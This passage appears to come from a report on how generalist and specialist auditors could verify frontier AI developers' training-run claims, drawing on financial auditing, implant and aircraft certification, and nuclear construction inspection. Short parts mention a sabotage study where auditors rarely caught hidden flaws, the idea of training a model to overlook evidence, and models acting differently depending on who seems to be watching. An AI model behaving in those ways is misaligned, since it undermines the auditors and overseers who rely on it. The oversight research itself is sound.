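| Independence | PIP appointed the certifier | The main gap, since Boeing employed the people who were checking its work |

A generalist could probably have caught PIP by comparing purchases of approved silicone with the number of implants sold. Compute accounting uses the same kind of comparison, so the case suggests that generalists with the authority to inspect invoices could help verify compute claims. It is less relevant to claims about training data, because a copied dataset may leave no invoice, and nobody can test a finished model for its training text as reliably as a laboratory can test an implant for its silicone.

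Some of Boeing's representatives already knew about the 737 MAX simulator test, so more technical skill among them wouldn't have solved the problem. More expertise inside the FAA might have helped, since its staff would have been better able to ask how MCAS had changed. An auditor who relies on a developer's engineers to explain the logs is in a similar position to the FAA, but probably a weaker one, because the FAA could refuse to certify the aircraft.

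### Do auditors check the thing itself?

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, offers a more general explanation for such failures in *The Audit Society* (1997). Large organisations are too complicated for an outsider to inspect directly, so auditors check the organisations' own systems of control. They check that a procedure exists, that someone is responsible for it and that the forms are complete. Organisations respond by building systems that are easy to audit. The resulting reports reassure people, but the underlying work may be no better. When an audit fails, people usually demand more auditing, which Power thinks can repeat the problem.

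The PIP case fits this argument well, because TÜV was checking a quality system while the factory used the wrong silicone. Something similar happened in AI when OpenAI and Anthropic accidentally graded their models' reasoning. An auditor who checked only the rule against doing so would have missed the breach.

Checking controls is often sensible because an auditor can open only a few hundred of a developer's files, while a working control protects all of them. The auditor can also review the screening procedure and then test a sample of files, so that each check makes up for some of the other's weaknesses.

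Short and colleagues accept that their results support critics such as Power who doubt that private auditors are objective. But they argue that because auditors' results vary in predictable ways, companies can improve audits by training auditors, rotating them and considering more carefully who is on each team.

Before the reform tested in the Gujarat trial, auditors were supposed to measure pollution directly, but they made up the measurements, so direct inspection can become a ritual too. After the reform, plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the worst polluters cleaned up, although the share of readings within the legal limit didn't rise significantly. This is good evidence that auditing can affect more than paperwork when somebody independent checks the auditors.

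Power's argument adds to the worry that generalists auditing training runs will examine whatever is easiest to read, usually policies and approvals. Specialists can make the same mistake if the terms of the audit confine them to documents. But generalists can also check the run directly, by counting chips or reading a sample of what graders received.

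## Staffing the audit: specialists, AI tools and legal qualifications

Few people can both trace an invoice and read training code, so most audits of a training run will need a team. Whoever leads it has to answer for the whole report, including work they couldn't have done themselves. Financial auditors already have rules for this, because a company's accounts may depend on the value of an oil field or the life expectancy of its pensioners.

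### Relying on a specialist

Two standards matter most here. Auditors in many countries follow International Standard on Auditing 620 (ISA 620) when they use an outside expert. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board has a similar standard, AS 1210, for specialists whom the auditor hires from outside. Both are about company accounts, but the steps would work for a training run:

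1. The auditor checks that the specialist is competent in the particular field and has no ties to the audited company that could bias the work.
2. The two agree what the specialist will do and who is responsible for what.
3. The auditor tests the specialist's inputs, assumptions and methods, and asks whether the conclusion is reasonable and fits the other evidence.
4. If the work isn't good enough, the auditor asks for more or finds another specialist.

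Under ISA 620, hiring an expert doesn't reduce the auditor's responsibility for the opinion. AS 1210 requires the auditor to check a specialist's work more thoroughly when it matters more to the conclusion, or when the specialist is less capable or less impartial.

In the example of the developer with 100,000 chips, the records show 180 million chip-hours of experiments and discarded runs. The lead auditor hires a specialist to find out whether any of these jobs produced weights that ended up in the released model. The specialist reports that none of the 40 largest did.

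The lead should first ask where the list of 40 came from. If the developer's staff supplied it, the lead can rebuild it by sorting the scheduler log by chip-hours. The lead should then ask how the specialist decided that a job hadn't contributed. Tracing which later jobs opened its checkpoints gives direct evidence, while going by its name means trusting the developer's label.

The lead can also conclude more than the specialist's statement supports. Suppose the 40 jobs used 120 million chip-hours, leaving 60 million that nobody examined. At 40% utilisation, a run large enough to reach the EU's main threshold takes about 7 million hours on these chips. The unexamined jobs could therefore include eight such runs, though only if the developer had split each one into smaller jobs. The specialist's statement is true, but the lead would be wrong to report that no experiment contributed to the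 model. A generalist can find this gap by subtracting the examined chip-hours from the total and dividing the remainder by 7 million.

### What the lead still has to know

ISA 620 requires the auditor to understand the specialist's field well enough to set the task and evaluate the result. For a training run, that might mean knowing at least the following.

| What the lead should understand | Question to ask the specialist | Answer that should cause concern |
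| --- | --- | --- |
| A model may come from several runs and start from older weights | Which runs does your conclusion cover? | "The main one" |
| Staff can copy a checkpoint and train the copy under another name | How did you look for copies? | "I searched for the project's name" |
| A setting can be on while the code ignores it | Did you watch the code run? | "The configuration file looked fine" |
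| Some people can edit the logs | Who could have changed this record? | "The training team gave it to me" |
| An estimate depends on its assumptions | Which assumption would change the answer if it were wrong? | "None of them" |

Learning this probably takes a few weeks of study rather than a degree. But these questions help the lead catch vague answers more than confident mistakes. For example, if a specialist has watched the grading code remove the model's reasoning but never tested it on reasoning that was cut off halfway, the lead may not know to ask about that case.

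For the most important claims, the lead could hire two specialists and have each write down a conclusion before seeing the other's. This would reveal disagreements the lead needs to resolve, but both specialists could still make the same mistake, especially if they learned the job at the same company.

The lead can also weaken the audit. Griffith found that financial auditors tended to make specialists' work fit their own view. To guard against this, the lead can write down what result would refute the claim before asking a specialist to read some code. Brundage and colleagues recommend the same practice for evaluations and call it pre-registration.

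### Three kinds of team

A large professional services firm could lead the audit and subcontract the technical work, or form a consortium with a specialised AI evaluator. Such a firm already employs people who confirm figures with suppliers and interview staff, and it can probably afford to lose a client. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that technical evaluators understand how models behave while assurance professionals know how to examine controls and evidence, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. This seems right, although Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, and so has an interest in arguing that such firms are needed.

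The firm risks becoming a front for a subcontractor who does all the substantive work. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest requiring the lead auditor to sign the findings, a practice that has improved results in financial auditing. Lead auditors who must sign have a reason to ask harder questions, but they still need enough technical knowledge to understand the answers.

A specialist evaluator such as METR can read the code and may have seen what went wrong at other developers, but it may have less practice with invoices and contracts. There are also few such organisations. Andrew Freedman estimates that there are a few dozen worldwide, according to NPR. His nonprofit, Fathom, campaigns for laws that would give them more work. Many of them test finished models, and only some of their staff could take on a training-run audit.

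Specialist evaluators also have little bargaining power. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several of them have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio got four days with Astra, although OpenAI had agreed to five. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "can almost dictate terms". This should be less of a problem for an audit of a finished run, because the records will still exist after the launch if the developer keeps them.

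The third option is to embed evaluators in the developer, as in Anthropic's partnership with Accenture. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed giving embedded evaluators access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams, and the right to publish what they find. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks even a million documents don't help an auditor do more, and that auditors mainly need access to people. The Hugging Face investigation partly supports this, as the researchers understood how the agents organised themselves only on their last day at OpenAI's offices.

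Yet Chiodo also criticises the plan. He expects that auditors who have a desk at the company and go to its Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have become almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Both also object to Anthropic's right to redact proprietary or security-sensitive information, even though Amodei ruled out redacting a finding just because it was unfavourable.

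Accenture also has a more ordinary conflict of interest. NPR reports that Accenture works with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses, and that neither company's press release addressed this.

Chiodo argues that an audit team has to match the development team role for role, because it can't audit a role it lacks. If so, a generalist firm would need dozens of subcontractors. This may be reasonable for an audit of the whole company, but it seems excessive for one claim. An auditor checking the chip-hours of a named run, for example, doesn't need an expert on image data.

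A generalist firm with one or two subcontractors looks like the best choice for compute claims, since most of the work is tracing and confirming records. Claims about practices depend much more on code and on what staff remember, so the auditor needs people who can spend time inside the company. To limit capture, these embedded specialists could collect the evidence, while a lead who has never worked at the developer judges it and signs the report. The specialists could also rotate.

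### Shares, careers and fees

Many of the best-qualified specialists used to work for a leading developer and still hold equity in it. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding equity in the company they audit, and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. Former employees can't always sell their shares, because many developers are private and finding a buyer may take time. Indirect holdings also complicate the rule, since anyone with an ordinary index fund may own a small piece of a developer.

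Financial auditors usually impose a cooling-off period on people who move between an auditor and a client. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees work as subcontractors with a narrow technical task where a long cooling-off period would exclude too many experts. That would make some sense for a claim about graders, because someone who left the developer last year may know which file to open, and a specialist without shares in the developer can then confirm what is in it. Similarly, AS 1210 has the auditor test the work of a less impartial specialist more thoroughly or hire another one.

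Personal ties are harder to avoid. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the consultancy Adelard and has worked in nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have met during their careers. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with AI company employees.

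METR otherwise takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, but it can use their products without paying for all the computing power. It acknowledges that this access and its work on unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. An auditor can therefore depend on a developer without receiving a fee.

Most commercial auditors charge the companies they audit. Illinois and other jurisdictions forbid payment that depends on the result, but an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient. The Gujarat trial showed that qualified auditors can be far more honest when someone other than the audited company assigns and pays them. Brundage and colleagues want research on other ways to pay auditors, and hoped for progress by the end of 2026.

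Some professions also limit how much of a firm's income may come from one client, typically to 10% or 15%. A firm whose only clients were six leading developers paying equal fees would get about 17% of its income from each and exceed both limits. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that frontier AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors should take on other clients.

NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications and technology policy, warned in an earlier report on AI accountability that demand for qualified people who also meet the strictest tests of independence could exceed supply. Requiring credentials could reduce the supply further. Looser rules would bring in more auditors but might make their audits less effective. For training-run audits, the best compromise is probably to set strict rules for the person leading the audit and more flexible ones for specialists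 whose work somebody else can check.

### Can AI tools supply the missing expertise?

Language models can read code and logs much faster than people. A generalist could ask a model to explain a launch script, list every grader named in a configuration file or find the differences between two versions of a program. For tasks like these, the lead can catch the model's crudest errors by asking for the exact line and reading it.

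Asking the tool for a verdict is riskier. Suppose engineers changed the training code 10,000 times during a run, and 20 of those changes were harmful because they let graders see the model's reasoning. An AI tool that catches 90% of the harmful changes and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones will flag 18 harmful changes and about 200 harmless ones. A specialist then has about 218 changes to read instead of 10,000, but the tool has missed two harmful changes. A generalist who reads only the list of flags can't tell which of the flagged changes are harmful.

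These rates are invented, and an auditor would have to measure the real ones. A specialist could plant 59 known faults in a copy of the code. If the tool finds them all, the auditor can be 95% confident, by the sampling formula used for data files, that it catches at least 95% of similar faults. A deliberately hidden fault may look quite different, though. The specialist should also run the tool on code known to be sound, to count false alarms.

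The evidence on detecting deliberate deception is not very encouraging. The auditors in Shenoy and colleagues' sabotage study rarely identified the hidden flaws, even with the help of AI-written audits, though such tools might do better on honest mistakes. Human reviewers can also accept plausible but wrong explanations. One let through the fact-checker's partly false reasoning about DeepSeek-V3, and a generalist is even less likely to notice such a mistake.

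Many of the most capable tools also come from the companies that need auditing. When METR investigated OpenAI's agents, it used OpenAI's models for much of the analysis. A developer could in principle train a model to overlook certain evidence. A more likely problem is that the developer's engineers use the same model to write and review their code, so the model will miss the same mistakes in the audit that it missed the first time. The developer also decides which version of the model the auditor can use and for how long.

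Some evidence suggests that models respond differently to different users. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports that the models were more cautious, and their reasoning longer and more critical, with users who seemed to work at AI companies. The effects were small on average, and the study didn't test models as audit tools. An auditor should still measure a tool's error rates with the same account and instructions they will use in the audit.

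Using another company's model would reduce the auditor's dependence on the developer's model, but few developers will want to send their training code to a competitor. An open-weight model, which anyone can download, could run on the auditor's own machines in a room at the developer's offices. It might be less capable, but the auditor can keep the same version and repeat the analysis later. If the developer's model and the open-weight model give different results for a file, a specialist should read that file first.

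AI tools therefore seem most useful for helping specialists check more in the same amount of time. They can also help generalists learn what to ask, but they can't yet replace a specialist on a claim where one missed line of code would change the conclusion.

### What the rules require of an auditor

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Starting in 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to hire an independent auditor every year if they have more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model above the compute threshold that California also uses.

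The Act requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence", which must include experience of hiring or subcontracting to technical experts on frontier model safety. A generalist firm can therefore qualify through the specialists it hires, but a firm that has never hired one may struggle, however good its auditors are. Morrison Foerster describes the requirement as competence in frontier model safety, which sounds stricter than the Act.

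The Act also requires audits to be consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards", but doesn't name any. In American financial auditing, that phrase covers a standard on using specialists, so its checks on their competence, objectivity and assumptions might apply here too, though a regulator or court may have to decide.

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The lead auditor must sign the audit report, which must disclose conflicts of interest among the people involved. The Act's definitions don't include "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a subcontractor's shares in the developer would disqualify a firm or only need disclosing, and whether a partnership like Accenture's with Anthropic would count.

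These audits won't cover every training-run claim. They check whether the developer complies with the part of the Act about its safety framework, which also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer cites a training practice as a reason its model is safe, an auditor could have grounds to check that claim. But a company that understates its compute to stay below the threshold would never have to hire an auditor.

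California has instead opted for a state registry of auditors. CIO Dive reports that the governor signed both relevant bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a digest of the law, a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to act on selecting and regulating "independent verification organizations". These organizations must have demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks and in identifying the metrics and methods for doing so. Working groups will help the agency develop the criteria, so it isn't yet clear whether an auditor could qualify by hiring experts, as may be possible in Illinois.

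California's AB 1405 requires anyone who offers or conducts an AI audit to register first, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition is an advocacy group whose members testified for the California bills. According to a CalMatters digest of AB 1405, auditors also can't accept a job with a company while auditing it, or audit a company if some other tie could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity.

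Before SB 813 became law, an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection defined a "covered audit" as a check of an AI system or model against state law, or an assessment against an advanced safety standard. If the final law kept that definition, a check of chip-hours for an investor might fall outside it. Virginia, the third state in the coalition's article, has only asked a legislative commission to recommend how to license auditors.

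Developers can sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. For models with systemic risk, the Code calls for "adequately qualified" independent evaluators with expertise in the risk in question, experience of evaluating models and suitable information security. A developer can proceed without them if it searched early and found nobody qualified, or if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe. The Code's requirements for technical skill are stricter than the Illinois Act's, but they concern testing models, so someone who met them might have no experience of tracing chip-hours.

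ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 international standard for bodies that certify companies' AI management systems, requires certifiers to have staff competent in AI as well as auditing. The certificate covers how a company manages its AI, so a developer could hold one and still publish a wrong compute figure.

The accord that six AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 is the least specific of these rules. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on whether their controls operate as intended, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method.

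Desai objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. She recommends minimum qualifications and, where appropriate, accreditation, which firms like hers already have. The signatories have agreed to meet and develop standards, but until those standards exist, each can choose an auditor with whatever expertise it considers sufficient.

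## How nuclear construction is inspected, and where it has failed

Unlike the White House accord on AI, the US rules for building nuclear power plants specify in detail who checks the work and what qualifications they need. A reactor depends on thousands of welds, cables, pumps and concrete walls, many of which are hard to reach once the plant is running. Several parties therefore check the work, and one another, during construction. Even so, some large failures have gone unnoticed for years.

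### Who checks whom

Each construction contractor employs quality-control inspectors to make the first check. They compare the work with the drawings and sign off on it. They aren't allowed to inspect their own work, but they have the same employer as the people whose work they inspect.

The utility that will own the plant then audits its contractors. It can delegate almost any task, but as the licence holder it remains responsible for the result.

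An independent inspector also checks vessels, pipes and other parts that hold pressure. US regulations adopt a construction code from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) that requires an Authorized Nuclear Inspector to follow the work. The inspector works for an inspection agency, often an insurance company, and needs a commission from the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors. The contractor pays the agency, which creates a conflict of interest like that of the pollution auditors in Gujarat. But the agency and inspector could lose their credentials for passing bad work, and the contractor can't certify a part without the inspector's signature.

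Finally, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspects samples of the work, can halt construction and decides whether the plant may operate. *Improving Quality and the Assurance of Quality in the Design and Construction* (Altman, Ankrum and Brach, 1984), a study by NRC staff for Congress also known as NUREG-1055, stresses that the NRC is responsible for public health and safety, not for the quality of the plant. The NRC can protect the public by refusing a licence to a badly built reactor, but a utility that learns of a fault this way loses a great deal of money.

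### The 18 criteria of Appendix B

Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50 is the NRC's main regulation on quality assurance, according to the agency's guide to its rules, *Regulations, Standard Review Plan, SECY Paper, and NUREG-1055 Regarding Quality Assurance*. Before 1968, the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, did little inspection of plants under construction. That year, a licensing board halted hearings on the Zion plant in Illinois until its owner presented a quality programme and the commission wrote criteria for judging it. The commission drew on military, space and reactor projects to write Appendix B, which took effect in June 1970.

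Its 18 criteria cover the whole project, from organisation and design to purchasing, storage, testing and records. Six of the requirements are especially important for an inspector.

*Document control* ensures that everyone works from the current drawing, which is hard because engineers keep changing the design during construction. The NRC's *Quality Assurance Case Study Working Paper Case B* (1983) describes a project without major quality problems, apparently the first two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia. Even there, the staff didn't tightly control the destruction of obsolete drawings, so a contractor could have built from an outdated one.

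*Material traceability* links each important part to its origin. A length of pipe carries a number that identifies the certificate for its batch of steel. If the mill later reports a bad batch, the utility can find every pipe made from it.

A *hold point* is a stage at which work may not continue until an inspector signs off. Hold points are most useful when the next step will hide the last one, as when workers pour concrete over steel bars. In Case B, the NRC warned that some contractors, including the electrical contractor, could miss hold points because they had no procedures for when an inspector wasn't immediately available.

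To qualify, inspectors need training and experience in the particular kind of inspection they do, so an inspector who can judge concrete isn't automatically qualified to accept a weld.

A *non-conformance report* records work that doesn't meet a requirement. Engineers then decide whether to reject, repair or rework the item, or to accept it as it is, which requires a technical justification. The number of reports is hard to interpret. In about seven weeks, the Case B project processed 463 non-conformance requests and 1,389 requests to change the design in the field. The NRC's team suspected a weakness in the design process, but the numbers also show that people were reporting problems.

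*Audits* check whether the rest of the programme works. The NRC's *Quality Assurance Program Requirements (Design and Construction)* (1985) recommended that organisations audit each part of their own programme at least once a year. Utilities were to audit most suppliers every three years and review those suppliers' performance every year. Several customers could share one audit of a supplier, but each remained responsible for deciding whether it was adequate. Utilities could skip the audit for simple, standard parts that they could test on delivery.

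### Why inspecting a finished weld isn't enough

Appendix B has a separate criterion for "special processes", such as welding and heat treatment. Inspectors can't tell everything about how a weld was made by examining the finished weld, and the same is true of a finished AI model. An X-ray can show a gas bubble or a lack of fusion, but not whether the steel cooled too quickly and became brittle. Testing directly for brittleness means cutting out the weld and breaking it, so the tested weld can't be used.

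Engineers therefore test the method beforehand. They write a welding procedure that specifies conditions such as the type of steel, the filler metal, the range of thicknesses and the temperature. A welder follows it to make a test piece, and a laboratory cuts the piece into strips and measures how much force they withstand and whether they crack when bent. If the results meet the code, the procedure is qualified for a defined range of conditions. An important change, such as a different kind of steel, requires a new test.

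Each welder also has to pass a test. Someone who can weld a pipe flat on a bench may struggle to weld one overhead in a cramped room, so the qualification covers only certain positions and sizes. It normally expires if the welder doesn't use that type of welding for six months.

Appendix B also treats X-raying and similar examinations as special processes. If a radiographer aims the source badly, a cracked weld can look sound in the image. The radiographer therefore needs a qualified procedure, and the person interpreting the image needs training in that method.

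These tests don't guarantee a good weld, because a qualified welder can make a mistake or ignore the procedure. Inspectors still have to watch some of the work and examine the result. The qualification gives them good reason to believe that a weld made in the approved way has properties they can't see.

### One weld, from the steel mill to the final signature

Suppose a contractor has to join two steel pipes that would carry cooling water in an emergency. In simplified form, the work would proceed as follows.

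| Stage | Who does the work | Who checks it | What the checker has to know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steel | The mill tests a sample from the batch and certifies the results | A receiving inspector compares the certificate with the order and the number on the pipe | How to read a certificate and recognise a missing test |
| Welding procedure | A welding engineer writes it, and a laboratory tests the sample weld | The contractor's quality staff and the independent inspector check that it covers this job | Which changes in steel, thickness or method require a new test |
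| Welder's qualification | The welder makes a test weld | A quality-control inspector checks the record | Whether the qualification is current and covers this position |
| Alignment | Pipefitters clean the ends and line them up | A quality-control inspector measures the gap and signs the hold point | How to use the gauges and read the drawing |
| Welding | The welder fills the joint in layers | A quality-control inspector checks the filler metal and temperature | What the procedure allows, and what a poor layer looks like |
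| X-ray | A radiographer makes the image | A qualified film reader looks for flaws | How to distinguish a crack from a scratch on the film |
| Pressure test | The contractor fills the pipe with water at high pressure | The independent inspector looks for leaks | Whether the gauge is accurate and the test includes this joint |
| Final record | The contractor assembles the documents | The independent inspector signs the code report, and the utility reviews the file | Whether the records are complete and agree with one another |

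The signatures for these stages go on a sheet of paper, often called a traveller, that stays with the joint. The independent inspector can add hold points to the traveller, for example to watch the first layer of welding. If the film reader finds a crack, the contractor has to grind it out, repair the weld under a qualified procedure and X-ray it again.

Months later, a utility auditor might pick this joint from a drawing and trace its records. The auditor would check that the welder's qualification was valid on the day of the weld, that the filler metal came from an approved batch and that the inspector signed before the next stage began. Someone who had never welded could do most of this, but could not judge whether the film reader missed a crack. The auditor would need another qualified reader to check the film.

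The NRC might never examine this joint. If it does, its inspector can repeat any of the checks, but nobody at the construction site normally repeats all the mill's tests on the steel. The chain of checks therefore starts with a certificate that most people have to take on trust.

### Agreeing the tests in advance at Vogtle 3 and 4

Under the older American system, a utility got a permit to build a plant and applied for permission to operate it later. It could spend years on construction before finding out what evidence the regulator would accept. Vogtle 3 and 4, two newer reactors in Georgia, each had a combined licence covering both construction and operation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued the two licences in 2012, with a list of inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria (ITAAC) that the utility had to meet before loading fuel.

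Each item lists a design commitment, how the utility will check it and what result counts as a pass. For example, the utility might have to run a safety-related pump and show that it delivers at least a certain flow. For some welds, the required check is an inspection, and the criterion is that a report exists and concludes that the examinations met the ASME code. This criterion is less direct, because the report can exist and still be wrong.

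Vogtle originally had more than 800 of these items for each reactor. The NRC approved changes that combined or removed many of them, leaving 398 for Unit 3 and 364 for Unit 4. The utility, Southern Nuclear, sent the NRC a notice for each completed item explaining how it had met the criterion. In August 2022, the NRC concluded that Unit 3 had met all its criteria, and in July 2023 it concluded the same for Unit 4.

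The NRC reviewed the notices but directly inspected the work behind only some of the items. To choose them, its staff first sorted the items into families with similar components and activities, such as welding of pipes or testing of electrical equipment. Experts then scored the items on several factors, including:

- how important the item was to safety
- how likely the builder was to make a mistake
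- how much experience the industry had with that kind of work
- whether another inspection or test was likely to reveal a problem.

Inspectors concentrated on the higher-ranked items and covered each family. This is sensible when a mistake in one valve matters far more than in another. But the items weren't a random sample, so the NRC couldn't use the results to claim, say, 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the rest were faulty. It had to rely on engineering judgement and on its wider inspections of how Southern Nuclear controlled the work.

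Those wider inspections proved important in 2021, when the NRC found that some safety-related cables at Unit 3 lacked the required separation from other cables, and that Southern Nuclear had been slow to identify and correct the problem. The next year, incomplete or missing inspection records for installed materials and equipment helped delay the project further. The criteria agreed in advance had made clear what the builder had to prove, but somebody still had to produce the proof as the work went along.

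### What went wrong in the 1970s and 1980s

Altman and colleagues wrote their study because Congress wanted to know why five nuclear projects had developed serious quality problems: Marble Hill in Indiana, Midland in Michigan, Zimmer in Ohio, South Texas, and Diablo Canyon in California. All five had quality programmes on paper.

The researchers visited six projects. Marble Hill, South Texas and Diablo Canyon had experienced major problems, while Vogtle 1 and 2, St. Lucie 2 in Florida and Palo Verde in Arizona had not. At each site, a team typically spent five days interviewing 40 to 60 people, from senior managers to manual workers. The researchers walked through the plant but didn't inspect the construction, because they wanted to find out why problems had occurred, not to look for more. They also used a separate management study of Zimmer and a more limited review of Midland.

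Altman and colleagues concluded that the root cause was poor management. Some utilities had failed to control their projects, and quality assurance often broke down as part of a wider failure in planning, purchasing and supervision of contractors. Poor workmanship contributed, but it mostly resulted from these problems. Even a skilled worker may do a bad job when materials are missing, the design is late and the supervisor cares only about the schedule.

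Inexperience made this worse. Several of the utilities had built good coal or oil plants and expected a nuclear one to be similar. One chief executive called his company's first reactor "just another tea kettle". At one project, managers had been warned that the quality assurance manager might try to build an "empire", so they kept refusing his requests for more inspectors. Elsewhere, reports of bad work passed through three or four layers of management and lost most of their force before reaching anyone senior.

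Palo Verde is an exception. Its owner had never built a reactor, and the researchers added it to the study because its apparent success contradicted their emerging theory about experience. They found that the company had recognised its inexperience, recruited people who had built reactors and hired one very experienced contractor for design and construction. Midland was the opposite case. Its utility already owned two reactors and had an experienced contractor, but it had mostly watched while that contractor built the earlier plants.

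The conclusion about management is plausible, but the method had limits. The researchers knew beforehand which projects had failed, and that knowledge makes it easier to see bad management in the failures. They also studied only three of about 60 projects without known major problems, and acknowledged that undiscovered faults could move a project from one group to the other. Soon after the Palo Verde visit, a larger NRC inspection found four areas that warranted enforcement action, mostly involving start-up rather than construction.

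### How the regulator missed it

The study is just as critical of the NRC. Before issuing construction permits, the agency examined the proposed design but not whether the utility could manage the project. Once construction began, inspectors visited irregularly and spent too much time on paperwork relative to the work itself. The NRC prioritized operating reactors over construction, and construction over design. It also assumed that tests before start-up would catch anything dangerous.

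These weaknesses combined at Marble Hill. Inspectors from different disciplines visited separately for a week at a time, and each reported the defects in their own area. Nobody put the reports together and recognised that the whole programme was failing until shortly before the NRC stopped the work. According to the NRC's *Quality Assurance Case Study Working Paper Case A* (1983), the utility took the inspectors' focus on minor details as a sign that there were no major problems.

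About a year after the NRC issued the permits, it found concrete with gaps and badly mixed material. A month later, a former construction worker alleged that people had improperly patched defects in the concrete. The National Board independently confirmed that some piping didn't comply with the ASME code. These discoveries led to an intensive inspection by an NRC team, which then halted all safety-related work.

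The NRC let work resume in stages, with a hold point at each one, over about two and a half years. In that time, the utility hired experienced staff, set up a separate nuclear division and moved the division's head to the site. Three years after the shutdown, the NRC gave the utility's quality programme the highest rating. The utility abandoned the unfinished plant in 1984 because it had become too expensive.

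Altman and colleagues therefore recommended more team inspections, in which specialists could compare their findings daily, and more inspectors based permanently at construction sites. They wanted inspectors to look at finished work as well as procedures. One NRC regional administrator complained that the agency's rules had produced quality departments "short on technical expertise, long on bureaucratic paperwork". These departments were also largely isolated from the engineering they were supposed to improve.

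### Trying out third-party audits

Congress also asked whether utilities should have to hire independent auditors. The NRC tested the idea at four plants, although each utility chose its own auditor. Experienced NRC inspectors followed the auditors for several weeks and judged their work.

| Plant | Effort | Examples of what the auditors examined | Possible deficiencies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
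| Marble Hill | 8,000 hours | 56 welds, X-rays of 49 welds, concrete in 50 places | 19, of which 2 were valid, 8 were invalid and 9 were observations |
| Palo Verde | 16,000 hours | More than 15,000 documents, 55 welds, 132 valves | 89, of which 17 were valid, 31 were invalid and 41 were observations |
| South Texas | 4,000 hours | 165 welds, X-rays of 25 welds, 160 valves | 43, of which 13 were related to safety |
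| Midland | An estimated 20,000 hours | Three safety systems, from design to construction | 10, with about half the work done |

Specialists carried out these audits. Where the study gives figures, team members averaged 10 to 17 years of nuclear experience. Even so, about a third of the possible deficiencies they identified at Palo Verde were invalid. Readers can't use the numbers to rank the plants, because the auditors used different scopes and definitions.

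The Midland auditors took a "vertical slice", following one system from its design assumptions to the installed equipment. They repeated some of the original calculations and tried different methods. A "horizontal slice" would compare one feature, such as welding, across several systems. The vertical slice is better at finding mistakes made when one team passes work to another, but it leaves most of the plant unexamined.

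Altman and colleagues concluded that comprehensive third-party audits could add significantly to the NRC's own inspections. They recommended making the audits compulsory, with the first 12 to 20 months into construction and later ones about every two years. By the time of the first audit, the quality programme would have produced enough work to judge, but bad habits could still be changed. The NRC would set standards for the auditors' independence and qualifications, review their plans and monitor the audits.

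None of the four audits covered everything that the proposal required. Marble Hill's, for example, included little design review, while South Texas's concentrated on procedures. The trial didn't measure how many faults the auditors missed. It showed that such audits were practical and could find real problems, but the claim that they would have prevented a failure like Marble Hill rests on the NRC inspectors' judgement. The five commissioners who run the NRC hadn't endorsed the recommendations when they sent the report to Congress.

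The study also considered leaving the job to professional bodies. ASME and the National Board had already found pipework problems that the NRC had missed, but they covered only a few technical areas. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the utilities fund, had begun much broader evaluations of construction. It preferred to review management systems, arguing that this was more productive than checking a limited sample of design details. Altman and colleagues thought an acceptable audit had to do both. They also feared that utilities would be less open with the institute if it became a substitute regulator.

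### Forged certificates in South Korea

South Korea's reactors had a similar system of approved suppliers, certificates and tests, but in November 2012 the government announced that eight suppliers had forged 60 quality certificates for more than 7,000 parts over about ten years. The certificates were supposed to show that the parts, mostly ordinary items such as fuses and switches, were good enough for a nuclear plant. The state-owned operator, Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, began investigating after a tip from outside the company and shut down two reactors at Yeonggwang to replace the parts.

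A more serious case followed in May 2013, when the Nuclear Safety and Security Commission, the country's regulator, announced that someone had falsified test reports for control cables at four reactors. These cables have to carry signals to safety equipment during an accident, when they may be exposed to heat, steam and radiation. Samples had failed part of the test, but the reports listed them as passing. The regulator ordered two operating reactors to shut down and kept the other two from starting until the cables were replaced.

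An anonymous informant had alerted the regulator, which then compared the reports with the original results from the overseas laboratory that ran the tests. A Korean testing company had altered the results before passing them on. The comparison didn't require much knowledge of cables, but nobody had obtained the original results before the tip. By October 2013, prosecutors had charged 100 people over the wider scandal, including a former head of the operator.

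### Irregular files at Creusot Forge

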